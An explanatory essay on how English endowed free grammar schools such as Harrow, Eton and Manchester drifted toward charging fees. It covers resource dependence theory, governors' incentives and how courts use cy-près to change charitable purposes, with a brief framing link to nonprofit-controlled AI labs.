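# Mission drift in charitable foundations: how English endowed schools came to charge fees, and what that predicts for AI labs controlled by nonprofits

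## What is an endowed charity, and what counts as drift from its purpose?

In February 1572 Elizabeth I granted a charter to John Lyon, a farmer from the parish of Harrow, north-west of London, for a free grammar school for the boys of the parish. The school is now Harrow, one of the best-known fee-charging boarding schools in England, and it is still a charity. The regulator's public register, in the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry for the school, carries the old name, "Free Grammar School of John Lyon". Further down, the same entry gives the charity's purpose as a public boarding school for boys and a day school. (In England a "public" school of this kind is a private one that charges fees.)

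Other English schools have histories like Harrow's. Kynaston, in *A history of private schools and reform*, lists Winchester (1382, for poor scholars), Eton (1440, a free education for 70 poor boys) and St Paul's (1509, free to all), and dates the growing dominance of fee-payers at such schools to the two centuries after 1600. A charity can end up serving people its founder did not have in mind while remaining the same charity in law. How this happens is a question about money and control as much as about schools, and it also arises in artificial intelligence. The law review essay *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* notes that two of the largest AI companies have put a nonprofit body in control of a business. One of them, OpenAI, is controlled by a charity with a public purpose but funded mostly by customers and investors.

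### How an endowed charity works

An endowed charity begins when a founder permanently gives away property, usually land or investments, to support a stated purpose. The charity keeps this property, called the endowment, and spends the income from it on that purpose. Lawyers call a charity's stated purposes its objects, and the property must be used for them no matter who runs the charity.

Lyon's school could hold property worth up to £100 a year, according to Goodall's *The exquisite architecture of Harrow School*. The statutes Lyon drew up in 1591, summarised in the Victoria County History's *Schools* (1969), set out what the income was to provide: a master at £20 a year, an assistant called the usher at £10, and a fixed list of texts for each of five forms. "Free" meant only that the teaching was free, and parents had to supply paper, ink, pens, books, candles, and bows and arrows.

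A boy entitled to this teaching under the founder's terms was called a free scholar, or foundationer. From the start, Lyon also let the master take "foreigners", boys who paid a fee, as long as the children of the parish did not suffer by it.

The governors hold the endowment and are responsible for it. They cannot sell it and keep the proceeds, and in many foundations they choose their own successors. A charity differs most from a company in having no shareholders, who could vote out the directors if they disliked what the managers were doing. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* therefore asks who will make sure that a charity's managers pursue its mission.

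Parents who pay fees will not hold a school to its charitable purpose. They can complain about the lessons they have bought or take their children away, but they have no right to insist that the school teach the poor, and little reason to want it to. Pupils with free places do have a reason, but they are children, and those who lose most are the ones who were never admitted. English law therefore gives the job to a public officer, the Attorney General, who enforces charitable purposes on behalf of everyone. The Attorney General depends heavily on somebody bringing a complaint, which costs money. The historian Lowe, in *The charitable status of elite schools*, describes a Lord Chancellor conceding in 1846 that many small charities could not afford to go to court.

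*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* more hopefully argues that purpose can partly replace oversight by shareholders, because people who believe in what an organisation is for need less supervision. This is partly right, but a schoolmaster may be devoted to Latin verse and indifferent to whose sons he teaches. His devotion then does not protect the boys of the parish.

### Fees, surpluses and the rule against paying them out

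A charity may charge for its services and finish the year with a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to owners. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this the non-distribution constraint in a 1980 article on why nonprofits exist. He argued that buyers who cannot easily judge the quality of what is on sale, such as a patient in an emergency or a parent choosing a college, have more reason to trust a seller with no owner to enrich.

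On this account, the non-distribution constraint protects the person who pays but not a boy who can't. A school can comply with it fully without having taught a free scholar in a hundred years.

The rule also has a gap, because it forbids payouts to owners but allows large rewards to staff. Harrow had no shareholders, and in the early 1860s its headmaster's official salary was only £50. But fees, the profits of his boarding house and other sources brought him about £10,000, or £6,000 after expenses, out of which he had to help maintain the buildings.

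A fee alone does not prove drift. Fees can pay for free places, or keep a school open when its endowment has shrunk. A founder who wanted poor boys taught would presumably prefer a school with some paying pupils to no school. *Nonprofit organizations in between the nonprofit and market spheres*, a review of 49 research articles, reports much harm from business practices in nonprofits but also finds that commercial income can make nonprofits more stable.

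### What counts as drift

Researchers use the phrase "mission drift" loosely. Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025), in *More Easy to Serve Inc*, call it a catch-all term and find it applied to nonprofits that put a funder's goals above their own, turn from the neediest to those who can pay, or stop criticising a government that funds them. They also raise the fair objection that an organisation that changes with its circumstances may be showing good sense.

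A narrower definition answers most of that objection. Mission drift is a lasting shift away from whom or what a charity was founded to serve, made without an open decision to change its purpose. The individual steps may be deliberate. For example, a school's governors could choose every year for a century to admit a few more paying pupils without ever voting to stop serving the parish.

Fraud is different from drift, though both occurred in the endowed schools. The reformer Henry Brougham told the Commons in 1819 that masters across the country enjoyed houses, land and ample salaries while they "teach no free scholars". At Taunton, Lowe reports, an 1818 survey found that a once celebrated school had had no scholars for years. Someone there was taking the charity's income and giving nothing for it. Drift, by contrast, can produce a full and well-taught school that serves different families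 from those the founder meant to help. A master who drew the endowed salary but taught only paying pupils is harder to classify, because he was arguably committing fraud and contributing to drift at the same time.

A school can also grow without drifting from its purpose. If it keeps forty free scholars and adds two hundred paying ones, the free scholars become a small minority but lose nothing, and the school still meets Lyon's condition about foreigners. It breaks that condition when it has fewer free places or when the free scholars can no longer get the teaching. In the mid-eighteenth century, Harrow let assistant masters and private tutors charge for lessons outside the classics, and few of the free scholars could afford them.

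A court, Parliament or a regulator can lawfully change a charity's objects by a binding order, called a scheme when a court or regulator makes it. Lyon's charter, for example, also anticipated an endowment for repairing two roads between Harrow and London. John Lyon's Charity, which traces its endowment to that charter in *Our History*, has made grants since 1991 for purposes other than road repair. People can oppose such a change at the time because it is made openly under legal authority, whereas drift gives them no such opportunity. An open amendment can, however, ratify drift that has already happened.

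### Four ways to measure it

A school's source of income is the easiest thing to measure, though also the easiest to get wrong. The obvious measure is the share that comes from the endowment rather than from fees. At Harrow, however, much of the fee money went to the headmaster and to the masters who ran boarding houses as private ventures, so the governors' accounts alone would have made the school look far more dependent on Lyon's land than it was. The measure has to include all the income people drew from the school, including fees that do not appear in the governors' accounts.

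Counting who benefits has two weaknesses as a test of drift, although it sounds simpler. First, a count doesn't explain why numbers fall. Harrow had more than 230 boys around 1770, and under the next headmaster the number of free scholars fell to seven or eight. Local families complained in 1806 about bullying and expense, but also about the limited value of a classical education, so some may not have wanted what the school offered. Second, a count can hold steady while the people behind it change. By the mid-nineteenth century, well-to-do parents were moving to Harrow to claim free places for their sons, and estate agents sometimes mentioned the privilege in their advertisements. By the early 1860s, all the foundationers came from what the Victoria County History, quoting the evidence of the time, calls the "higher classes", but a count of free scholars would still have included them all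 as evidence that the school was fulfilling John Lyon's purpose.

Another measure of drift is who makes the decisions. The governors held formal power throughout, but by the 1860s they had apparently left the headmaster in complete control. Formal and actual control can differ for decades without anyone amending a document, so a charity's constitution alone is a poor guide to who decides.

The wording of a charity's purpose is on public record, but it tends to change only after the charity's practice has. Lyon's school was originally for the boys of one parish. The register now gives its area of benefit as "national", and the word "free" survives only in the name. New statutes followed an Act of Parliament in 1868, but by then paying boarders had dominated the school for generations. The wording is almost useless as a warning of drift, though it helps to date when the change became official.

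### Why the source of money might matter

Income is the first thing to watch because, according to resource dependence theory, organisations come to serve whoever supplies the resources they cannot do without. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out the theory in *The External Control of Organizations*, building on the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power, in which B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's dependence grows the more it wants what B controls, and shrinks as it finds other places to get it. In *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Jaquette says an organisation's dependence depends on the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance is partly a matter of size, but Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that even a small input is critical if the organisation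 would stop working without it. Inside the organisation, people who bring in the critical resource gain influence, and they or their allies end up choosing the leaders.

Applied to a school, this theory implies that fees bring more outside influence than rent, because a parent can take his money elsewhere next term, while a tenant on the school's land owes rent whichever boys the school admits. As fees outgrow the endowment, the theory predicts that the headmaster who attracts paying families will gain power relative to the governors, teaching and admissions will shift towards what those families want, and free scholars, who bring in no money, will become a lower priority. This can happen without anyone intending it. Of the four measures, income should change first and wording last.

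A charity's paying customers sometimes openly claim a say in how it is run. In 1771 the boys of Harrow petitioned the governors over the choice of a headmaster, arguing that their wishes should carry some weight because most of them were "independent of the foundation". The governors appointed someone else, and the boys wrecked a governor's carriage.

Nienhüser, reviewing several decades of studies, judges the theory well confirmed. In one of those studies, Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the state were more willing to meet its demands. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are less convinced. They point out that the early evidence on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms within them. Critics also complain that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor, and Wry et al.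 (2013) set out to answer them in *More than a Metaphor*.

The best figures for nonprofits come from Suykens and colleagues, who surveyed organisations in Belgium, Sweden and two American states in 2022. About one in five agreed, to some degree, that they sometimes put easy-to-reach people ahead of those with more complex needs. Organisations facing more competition for resources reported this more strongly. So did those with more commercial income, but the link was weak. Each extra percentage point of income from sales and investments was associated with a rise of 0.01 on a nine-point scale, so an organisation with only such income would score about one point higher than one with none. Leaders were reporting on their own organisations, and response rates were below 20 per cent. Because the survey covered a single date, it cannot show whether competition and commercial income came before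 the behaviour or after it. Its measure of commercial income also combines sales with investment returns, which are the closest equivalent to an endowment's income. The results give some support for the direction the theory predicts, but very little evidence of a strong effect.

American public universities are a closer parallel to Lyon's foreigners. In *Tuition rich, mission poor*, Jaquette, Curs and Posselt describe universities with a founding commitment to access that now have an incentive to recruit students from other states, who pay more and tend to be richer. A draft by two of the three researchers, reported by HuffPost, found that low-income enrolment fell at leading state universities as the share of out-of-state students rose. State legislatures had been cutting the universities' funding at the time, so the universities sought the higher fees partly to replace lost money.

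The theory is weakest on how an organisation responds to the pull. Pfeffer and Salancik describe several responses, including giving in, stalling and finding another source of money, but, as Nienhüser complains, they never say systematically when an organisation will choose each one. Under the theory, two schools with the same endowment and the same fees could treat their free scholars quite differently.

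## How did schools founded to teach without charge come to live on fees?

Some of the oldest free schools allowed paying pupils from the beginning. William of Wykeham's statutes for Winchester, completed in 1400, provided for 70 poor scholars and let up to ten sons of noble or influential friends of the college study there at no cost to the college. Henry VI followed this model at Eton in the 1440s. He endowed 70 scholars and allowed up to twenty boys from noble and other favoured families to board in the college at their own expense. Eton's master also had to teach, without charge, any other boy who came from elsewhere in England. These boys lodged in the town and became known as oppidans.

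Eton's founder let families pay for board but not for teaching. By the early 1860s the oppidans, the pupils who were not scholars, paid for both and outnumbered the scholars by roughly ten to one. Eton and Winchester each still had their 70 scholars, though not necessarily poor ones. *Against Private Schools* (Martin, 2019) repeats Winchester's 1818 defence that its pupils were poor and only their parents were rich.

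Smaller foundations set their own rules on fees, and the *Taunton Report* (1868) gives the fullest account of them. In it, a royal commission, the Schools Inquiry Commission, reported on 782 endowed schools outside the nine Clarendon schools. Some founders limited the number of free scholars, with limits ranging from 3 to 144, and let others pay to attend. Llanrwst, in Wales, charged entrance fees on a sliding scale, from 2s 6d for a knight's son to nothing for the truly poor. Manchester's statutes of 1525 required the master to teach every child who came and to take no money for it.

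Founders disagreed about whether to allow fees because either choice had drawbacks. A fee might keep a poor boy out, and if only the other boys paid, the master might neglect him. But a ban on fees limited the school to the income from its endowment.

### What "free" meant

Some writers have denied that these schools ever promised free teaching. Benjamin Kennedy, headmaster of Shrewsbury, told the Clarendon Commission that a "free school" was one free from the control of a superior body, such as a cathedral chapter or a monastery. Some evidence supports this reading. The Latin word *liber* did not by itself mean "without payment", and in legal language a free chapel was one outside the bishop's jurisdiction. Many free schools also charged small sums for admission, or for brooms and candles.

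The Spectator's *Endowed Schools and the Poor* (1886) also denied that "free" meant without charge, and added that founders had never had the labouring poor particularly in mind. It was a reply to Radical politicians who accused the reformers of endowed schools of robbing the poor. The magazine claimed that the history was clear to anyone who read the Schools Inquiry Commission's report. But the Commission called "without payment" the legal and usual sense of "free", and found that the grammar schools had mostly been free of charge.

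Later scholarship mostly agrees. *The Term "Public School"*, an appendix to the official Fleming Report of 1944, calls Kennedy's view untenable and judges "taught gratis" the most probable meaning. Its best evidence comes from two Somerset grammar schools founded a few miles apart in the 1660s. The master at Martock could charge every boy ten shillings a year. The master at Langport could charge outsiders the same amount but had to teach local boys for nothing. People always called Langport's school the Free Grammar School and never used that name for Martock's.

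The Spectator's claim about the pupils was better supported. The school at Wye (1447) was to teach "both rich and poor" for free, and the founders of Bruton (1519) and Knaresborough (1616) used similar words. Lawrence Sheriff, who founded Rugby in 1567, meant it chiefly for the children of two named places and did not require them to be poor. Viscount Lonsdale openly intended his school at Lowther (1697) for gentlemen's sons. Martin describes all nine Clarendon schools as founded for the children of the poor, which is more accurate for the scholars of Winchester and Eton than for Rugby.

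The documents usually support a promise of free teaching to boys of every rank, with particular care that poor boys should not be left out. When some of those choosing pupils for the cathedral school at Canterbury wanted to admit only gentlemen's sons, Archbishop Cranmer replied that a poor man's son who was apt to learn should take the place of a gentleman's son who was not. The presence of rich pupils at a grammar school is therefore not in itself a sign of drift.

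The Schools Inquiry Commission also concluded that founders banned fees for the sake of the boys, not to save money for parents who could afford to pay. This is plausible, but it was convenient for a commission that was about to recommend fees, and Manchester's statutes made no exception for the rich.

### Fixed incomes and rising costs

A founder could endow a school with land or with a rentcharge, a fixed yearly payment from land that someone else owned. Rents from land could rise with prices, but a rentcharge of £6 was still £6 two centuries later. Gomez (1987), in *The Endowed Schools of Lancashire*, finds that schools with variable endowments were generally better off than those with fixed ones, which lost value to inflation. Martin identifies 1760 to 1815 as a long period of inflation that hurt many grammar schools.

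Land did not guarantee a rising income either, because a long lease could fix the rent. In 1763 the managers of Monmouth School's estate at New Cross and Deptford, near London, let much of it for 150 years. Bedford's charity, whose endowment was also in London, fared better and had £13,000 a year by the 1860s. Doncaster's school property brought in £19 10s in 1827, including the rent of three church pews. Many founders also set the master's pay as a fixed sum of money, as Lyon did at Harrow, so even a school with growing rents might offer too little for an able man to live on.

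Meanwhile, teaching had become expensive. The Schools Inquiry Commission put the cost of first-rate instruction at about £20 a boy each year in a large school that kept pupils until 18, £8 to £10 where they left at 16, and £3 to £5 where they left at 14. These figures excluded buildings and board.

If the endowment yields E pounds a year and each pupil costs c pounds a year to teach, the endowment can pay for E/c free places. If the school also collects F pounds a year in fees, the endowment's share of its income is E/(E+F). The table applies these formulas to an imaginary school that has 50 pupils, receives £100 a year from its endowment, and charges paying pupils exactly what it costs to teach them.

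| Cost per pupil (c) | Free places (E/c) | Paying pupils | Fees (F) | Endowment's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 50 | 0 | £0 | 100% |
| £5 | 20 | 30 | £150 | 40% |
| £10 | 10 | 40 | £400 | 20% |
| £20 | 5 | 45 | £900 | 10% |

The endowment, the number of pupils and the £2 are invented. The other three costs are the commission's figures for its three kinds of school, using the top of the range where it gave one. Rising costs are enough to make this school lose nine-tenths of its free places, even if nobody behaves badly, provided that the governors want to keep the same number of pupils and quality of teaching.

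Extra paying pupils can even fund more free places. If the school in the bottom row takes another 50 paying pupils, the endowment's share of income falls to about 5 per cent. If it also charges all 95 paying pupils £22 instead of £20, it has a surplus of £190, enough for nine more free places. This supports part of the Spectator's argument that fee-payers benefited poor scholars, who got better buildings and better masters as a result. Whether poor scholars also got more places depended on who kept the surplus.

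The imaginary school was not unusually poor. Of the 782 schools on the commission's list, 483 had less than £100 a year from endowment after expenses. The listed schools had a combined net endowment income of £195,184 a year, and those that taught beyond the elementary level had 36,874 boys. That comes to a little over £5 a boy, and more than a fifth of the money belonged to one London school, Christ's Hospital. Spread evenly, the money would have paid to teach boys until they were 14, but not to prepare them for university.

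In 1868 The Spectator gave a much larger total, £450,000, for all grammar-school endowments, but the two figures are compatible. The commission's figures for the gross income of the schools it covered and the Clarendon nine, plus their pupils' university scholarships, add up to about £443,000. A large part of that went on running the estates, repairing the buildings and supporting almshouses on the same foundations.

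### Rich schools charged too

Small endowments can't be the whole explanation, because the richest schools, the nine Clarendon schools, also came to charge fees. The Schools Inquiry Commission gave their combined net endowment income as £57,745 and their pupils as 2,956, which is about £19 10s a boy and almost exactly what the commission thought first-rate teaching cost. On average, the schools had enough to teach all their pupils without charge, at a time when most of those pupils paid.

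The schools' incomes varied widely around this average. Harrow, Westminster and Shrewsbury each had less than £2,000 a year. Eton and Winchester had much more, but they also had to feed and house their scholars and support their fellows. Some of the nine could not have taught everyone free. But the nine schools' combined income was too large for poverty to be the main reason the group as a whole lived on fees.

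Reformers liked to cite Manchester's grammar school. In a Commons speech of 1833, which Lowe quotes, Richard Potter said the school had an income of more than £4,400 and taught only 150 boys, many of whom were not on the foundation and paid for their tuition. That is over £29 per boy, half as much again as the commission's later figure for the best teaching. The school had no obvious need to charge fees, and its statutes had forbidden the master to do so.

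Potter was attacking the school, so his figures need some care. He claimed that the same money could teach at least 3,000 boys, but that works out at about 29 shillings each, roughly the price of an elementary education, and Manchester's founder had wanted Latin taught. A generation later, the commission found an endowment income of £2,500 and 250 free boys. It named Manchester, with Birmingham and Bedford, as one of only three schools that gave a really high education free to large numbers. The income figures may differ because Potter used gross income and the commission net. Either way, Manchester had taken paying pupils when it was rich and went on to teach many boys free on what was apparently less. By then the commission was complaining that the free boys came from families "abundantly able to pay".

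A large endowment allowed a school to teach for free but did not guarantee that it would. A school with a small endowment could also stay free by teaching something cheaper than Latin and Greek. By the 1860s, 340 of the 782 schools taught neither language, except perhaps to one or two boys. At Tottenham, the endowment paid the full cost, £3 15s a head, of giving 42 labourers' sons an elementary education that an inspector called extremely bad. Good elementary schools under government inspection cost less than half as much per pupil.

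Schools with little money could therefore drift in two directions. Those that charged fees were more likely to keep the education the founder had intended but lost many of the boys, while those that stayed free kept the poor boys but often lost that education. The commission blamed free admission for the low standards, and one of its inspectors, James Bryce, found the worst mismanagement among the free schools of Lancashire. He may have partly reversed cause and effect, since a school so bad that nobody would pay for it had little choice but to stay free. But Bryce admired the free school at Abbeystead, which he ranked near the top of its class in the county.

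### What each boy was worth to the master

Even schools that could afford to teach scholars for free gave their masters no financial reason to do so. A master usually had a house and a fixed salary, so each additional free scholar meant more work for the same pay. Many masters could also take boarders on whatever terms they liked, and they normally kept the profit, as at Harrow.

Uppingham, in the east Midlands, was for most of its history a local grammar school of 30 to 60 boys that regularly sent pupils to Oxford and Cambridge. Edward Thring became headmaster in 1853 and built it up into a boarding school of about 300, with small dormitories, a gymnasium and a house for each group of boys. By the 1860s, profits on boarders had brought each assistant master's income to about £1,000 a year. The endowment still produced more than £1,000 a year, enough to teach at least 50 boys at £20 each.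 It could have supported the old local school without fees, but not Thring's school or his assistants' incomes.

Thring's school was by most accounts a better one, so the masters' incentives are hard to condemn outright. The alternative, paying a master well whatever he did, often worked badly. The head of Kington grammar school told an inspector that he had about £200 a year from the endowment and saw no point in trying to attract more pupils. At Thame two masters shared £300 a year, and the inspector found one boy in the school. A private school nearby had 120 pupils, all paying more than the grammar school charged. The Schools Inquiry Commission concluded that a master's pay should depend on the number of his pupils and the fees they brought in. This gave him a reason to fill the school but no reason to admit boys who could not pay.

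Masters who depended on boarders also had a reason to keep the free scholars away from them, because well-off parents objected to their sons mixing with free scholars. Three schools kept their free places but made them unpleasant to hold. At Dedham the 20 free scholars could not use the playground or mix with the boarders outside lessons. Bromsgrove dressed its 12 free scholars in blue coats and knee-breeches, and the other hundred or so boys despised them. At Guildford the ten free scholars won six of the fourteen class prizes in 1864, but only the 90 boarders could use the playground.

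Doncaster offers a rough test of whether money was the reason for this. From 1862 the town corporation chose ten free boys from the local elementary schools by competitive examination and paid the school £25 a year for each, as much as a good fee. The headmaster reported that the other pupils looked up to these boys, and most of them did well. The examination must also have helped, since it selected able boys, but this fashionable grammar school did welcome poor boys once they no longer cost the master anything.

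### Why local families stayed away

Many parents did not want the subjects the school was bound to teach. A boy who would start work at 14 needed arithmetic and clear handwriting more than Latin verse. After the Leeds judgment, schools could keep the classics free and charge for everything else, which suited few tradesmen. One father, suspicious of this arrangement, sent his son to a grammar school to learn only the subjects the founder had named. The master shut the boy out of the writing and arithmetic classes for a year, until his father took him away.

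Small fees were enough to exclude some families. The commission estimated that a charge of more than a shilling a week began to keep out boys of the classes it was studying, who were already better off than labourers' children. A school that charged more than four guineas (£4 4s) a year lost nearly all the families who wanted only an English education. Boarding cost far more than day schooling. At Brighton, the cheapest class of private school charged £2 a year for day pupils and £18 to £21 for boarders. Free tuition might therefore help very little if a family lived too far away for a boy to come home each night.

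Some schools used these obstacles on purpose. The commission found that some schools charged day fees so high that only a few local boys could pay them, and that some enforced Latin and Greek more strictly to keep out local boys who were going into trade. Martin gives a similar account of Rugby, where Thomas Arnold, headmaster from 1828, closed the free lower school. Poor boys then had to pay somebody else to teach them enough to get into the main school.

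Other changes came from outside the grammar schools. Elementary schools run by religious societies with government grants took many of the local children who had once had nowhere else to go. Better transport let richer parents choose a school in another county. A headmaster looking for pupils in 1860 therefore faced weaker demand from the parish and a growing national market for boarding places.

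But local demand had not disappeared, and fees did not always put people off. Atherstone, a town of fewer than 4,000 people, had 60 day boys at its grammar school, nearly all paying at least four guineas. Two of the best were the sons of an exciseman and a gardener. Nuneaton, a few miles away, had twice the population, but its free school had only 25 boys. Atherstone's school had an energetic master and active trustees. Although high fees could keep poor boys out, poor teaching and neglect could evidently empty even a free school.

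### Governors with little reason to object

The governors could have insisted on free places. They were often local gentlemen who served for life and sent their own sons to school elsewhere. Town councils, London guilds, cathedral chapters or Oxford and Cambridge colleges ran other schools. None of these governors depended on the votes or money of the families entitled to free teaching.

In *Grammar schools in Hanoverian England*, Oakeshott (1964) describes governors who sold school property and put the proceeds with local merchants who then defaulted. He warns that good governors attracted little comment, so the bad ones look more common than they were. By the 1860s the commission found little corruption but complained that governors did nothing. At Blandford Forum, three of the eleven trustees met in April 1860, and the trustees did not meet again until 1865. Burtonwood should have had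 fifteen trustees but had three, all too ill to act.

Even conscientious governors might think it sensible to allow fees. They needed an able master, the endowment would not pay for one, and letting him take boarders cost the charity nothing. The commission noticed that trustees found it "fairer and easier" to let a master make his own bargains than to find the money themselves. They could do this in good faith each time they appointed a master, and still leave their successors with a school that depended on boarders.

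The clergy could have spoken up for the parish poor. Bishops had the formal power to refuse a master a licence to teach, but Oakeshott finds that they seldom used it. The Church also gained from leaving some schools as they were, because a master's salary could top up a clergyman's income. At Slaidburn the curate always became schoolmaster, at £50 a year. At Barmby-on-the-Marsh the vicar received £97 a year from an estate on condition that he preached and taught a grammar school. There was no grammar school, and he gave £2 a year to the village school instead.

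Governors who did want to act risked heavy legal costs. Masters often held their posts for life, and removing one could mean a case in the Court of Chancery, which dealt with trusts and charities. One famous school had shrunk to six pupils before its governors, afraid of the legal costs, persuaded the master to leave with a pension of £187 10s a year. He was still drawing it more than twenty years later. The trustees of Fremington School did go to court, and spent £1,200 on the case when the school's income was £80 a year.

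## What could the courts do when a charity left its founder's terms?

Trustees who went to court, as Fremington's did, could ask a judge either to make the people running a charity obey the founder's terms or to change those terms. Enforcing the terms is usually the right remedy for drift, because the terms can still be carried out and the charity's practice has moved away from them. Parliament nevertheless made founders' terms easier to change in 1960 and again in 2006.

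### Suits and schemes

To enforce a school's terms, the Attorney General sued its governors in the Court of Chancery. The judge could refer the facts to a Master in Chancery, an official who looked into the endowment, salaries and number of pupils and wrote a report. After hearing argument on the report, the judge could accept it, reject it or ask for another, and a case might go on for years. In 1812 Parliament added a shorter procedure by petition.

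A judge who found that governors had broken the terms could order them to comply, or refuse to approve what they had spent. He could also make a scheme. Some schemes change only how a charity runs, such as who appoints the schoolmaster. A court needs a separate power, called cy-près, to change a charity's purpose.

Charities can start cases too. When Harrow's governors recently asked the High Court to change their school's purposes, they needed the Charity Commission's permission and had to name the Attorney General as defendant.

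### When a court may change a purpose

The courts could change a charity's purpose under a power called "cy-près", a Norman French term that judges took to mean "as near as possible". According to the appeal judge Lewison (2023) in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, the Court of Chancery would use this power only if the purpose had failed at the outset, had since become impossible, or left money over. If a charity was already at work and had no spare money, the court could act only once its purpose was impossible or impracticable.

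The new purpose also had to be close to the old one. In 1873 a judge refused to let a fund for freeing imprisoned debtors pay for a school for convicts' children, partly because he could find no trace of any wish to help children or education.

Eight years later, the Court of Appeal was more flexible about a gift made in 1643 to the poor of Kensington. The donor expected it to bring in £10 a year, half for the neediest parishioners and half for apprenticing poor boys. By 1881 the income was over £2,000, and Kensington had grown from a village into a wealthy London suburb. The Charity Commissioners drew up a scheme that also paid for hospitals, help for children at elementary schools, scholarships and evening classes. Some parishioners objected that this diverted money from the poor to education when there were still plenty of poor people to receive it.

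The court upheld the scheme. Lord Justice James reasoned that many poor families no longer wanted apprenticeships, so following the gift's exact terms would shut out most of the people the donor had meant to help. Both sides claimed to be defending the poor of Kensington. A court that may depart from a gift's terms has to decide between such claims.

Parliament widened the grounds for redirecting a charity's property (cy-près) in 1960, and the current list is in section 62 of the *Charities Act 2011*. A court or the Charity Commission can redirect property only if at least one ground applies. The examples here are invented, though the last is close to a real case.

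| Ground in section 62 | Example |
|---|---|
| The charity has achieved its purpose, or cannot carry it out as the donor directed and in the spirit of the gift | A fund to build a bridge that now stands |
| The purpose uses only part of the property | A school limited to ten pupils, with enough income to teach a hundred |
| The property would do more good if pooled with other property for similar purposes | Three tiny bread charities in one town |
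| The donor named an area that is no longer a unit, or an area or group of people that is no longer suitable or practical | A fund for the people of a valley now under a reservoir |
| Others now provide adequately for the purpose | A fund to repair a road that the council maintains |
| The purpose has become useless or harmful, or for another reason is no longer charitable in law | A fund to supply a medicine that doctors now know to be poisonous |
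| The purpose has in some other way stopped being a suitable and effective use of the property | A savings fund that can never reach its target |

For several of these grounds, including the last, the court must weigh the "spirit of the gift" against social and economic circumstances at the time of the change. The spirit of a gift is the basic intention behind it, rather than its exact words or conditions. Judges look for it in the whole document and in evidence of how the gift came about. Current circumstances have been part of the test only since 2006.

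If a scheme or some other authority has already changed a charity's purposes, the "original purposes" in section 62 are the purposes as changed. The court therefore asks whether those purposes are now failing, not how far the charity has moved from its founder's.

### How a court chooses a new purpose

In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in the bank Barings, anonymously gave about £500,000 to the nation. Trustees were to let the money grow until it could pay off the whole national debt, alone or with other funds. Farrer hoped its growth would persuade other rich men to contribute, and a few did. By July 2020 this National Fund had reached £512 million, but the debt was £2,004 billion.

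In *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, the High Court judge Zacaroli (2020) first had to decide whether the money still belonged to charity. Descendants of Farrer's sisters argued that the gift was invalid and that the fund should go back to the donors' estates. Zacaroli held that the gift was valid and charitable but that its purpose had failed, because the chance of the fund ever matching the debt was "vanishingly small". He could therefore use cy-près, but this did not settle what the new purpose should be.

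The Attorney General wanted to put the money towards the debt at once. The trustee, a company called Zedra, wanted to turn the fund into a foundation for general charitable purposes across the United Kingdom. Section 67 of the *Charities Act 2011* requires a court making such a choice to consider three factors, none of which automatically outranks the others: the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the original, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective today.

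On the spirit of the gift, Zedra argued Farrer had wanted to benefit the nation and encourage generosity, which a general foundation could also do. Zacaroli thought Farrer had wanted to benefit the nation by freeing it from debt. On appeal, Lewison doubted parts of Zacaroli's reasoning but agreed with the result. He thought a court must find the spirit of the gift the donor made, not of another gift he might have made from the same motives.

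The Attorney General's proposal to pay off a little of the debt was also closer to Farrer's original purpose of paying off all of it. His deed had allowed the trustees to pay off part of it in a national emergency.

Zedra's argument about effectiveness was much stronger. An economist calculated that the plan would save the government £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to cut value added tax from 20 per cent to 19.9997 per cent. The national debt was due to rise by about £183 billion that year, so the fund, by then worth some £600 million, would cover a little over a day's increase.

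Zacaroli nevertheless chose the Attorney General's plan, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld him. Lewison wrote that the court's task was not to find the best use of £600 million, and that it could not question the wisdom of Farrer's gift. He also explained that an appeal court looks for a flaw in how the first judge weighed the considerations, rather than weighing them again. Another judge might have given more weight to effectiveness and been upheld too.

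The £600 million could have done good elsewhere, and Zacaroli had some sympathy with that argument. But people might give less if they expected courts to improve on their instructions. The case also shows that an English court may stay close to a donor's terms even after those terms have failed. That approach should help a poor boy whom a founder wanted to teach for free, but whether it does depends on what the court thinks the founder wanted.

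### Leeds: a school held to Latin and Greek

William Sheafield, a former priest of a chantry (an endowed chapel) in Leeds, left land in 1552 to pay a schoolmaster to teach all comers for free. *The development of higher education in Leeds* (Bassett, 1965) reports that by the 1790s his grammar school averaged only 44 pupils, although Leeds was growing fast. The trustees, known as the Committee of Pious Uses, said that nine-tenths of the boys went into trade or commerce, many leaving at 14. They decided to hire teachers of writing, accounts, French and other modern languages.

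The headmaster, Joseph Whiteley, denied that the trustees had the power to do so. The two sides agreed to a lawsuit in 1797, with the trustees paying the costs. The Master in Chancery, whose report reached the court in 1805, recommended adding French, German and mathematics. He left out writing and arithmetic because other schools in Leeds taught them cheaply and would lose pupils.

Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, refused to approve even this. He thought the court had to ask what education the founder had intended, not what would best suit the next generation in Leeds. He followed Dr Johnson in defining a grammar school as one that taught the learned languages grammatically. He also suspected the plan would benefit the merchants of Leeds more than the poor, and feared it would "turn out the poor Latin and Greek scholar altogether".

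By his own account, Eldon was using the founder's terms to protect poor boys. The historian Brian Simon, whom Bassett discusses, thought the merchants wanted a supply of clerks and that nobody had consulted the parents of poor scholars. Bassett replies that some of the people behind the plan were genuinely concerned about what the school offered.

If the school had money to spare, Eldon thought it better to reward the headmaster, even "very largely", than to pay for something the donors had not had in mind. A trustee reading this might conclude that the court would rather the surplus went to the master than to teaching French.

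Eldon accepted in his judgment that other subjects might be allowable if they attracted boys who would also learn Latin and Greek, and he sent the case back for another report. The trustees took it no further, apparently because of the expense, so this famous ruling remained an interim one.

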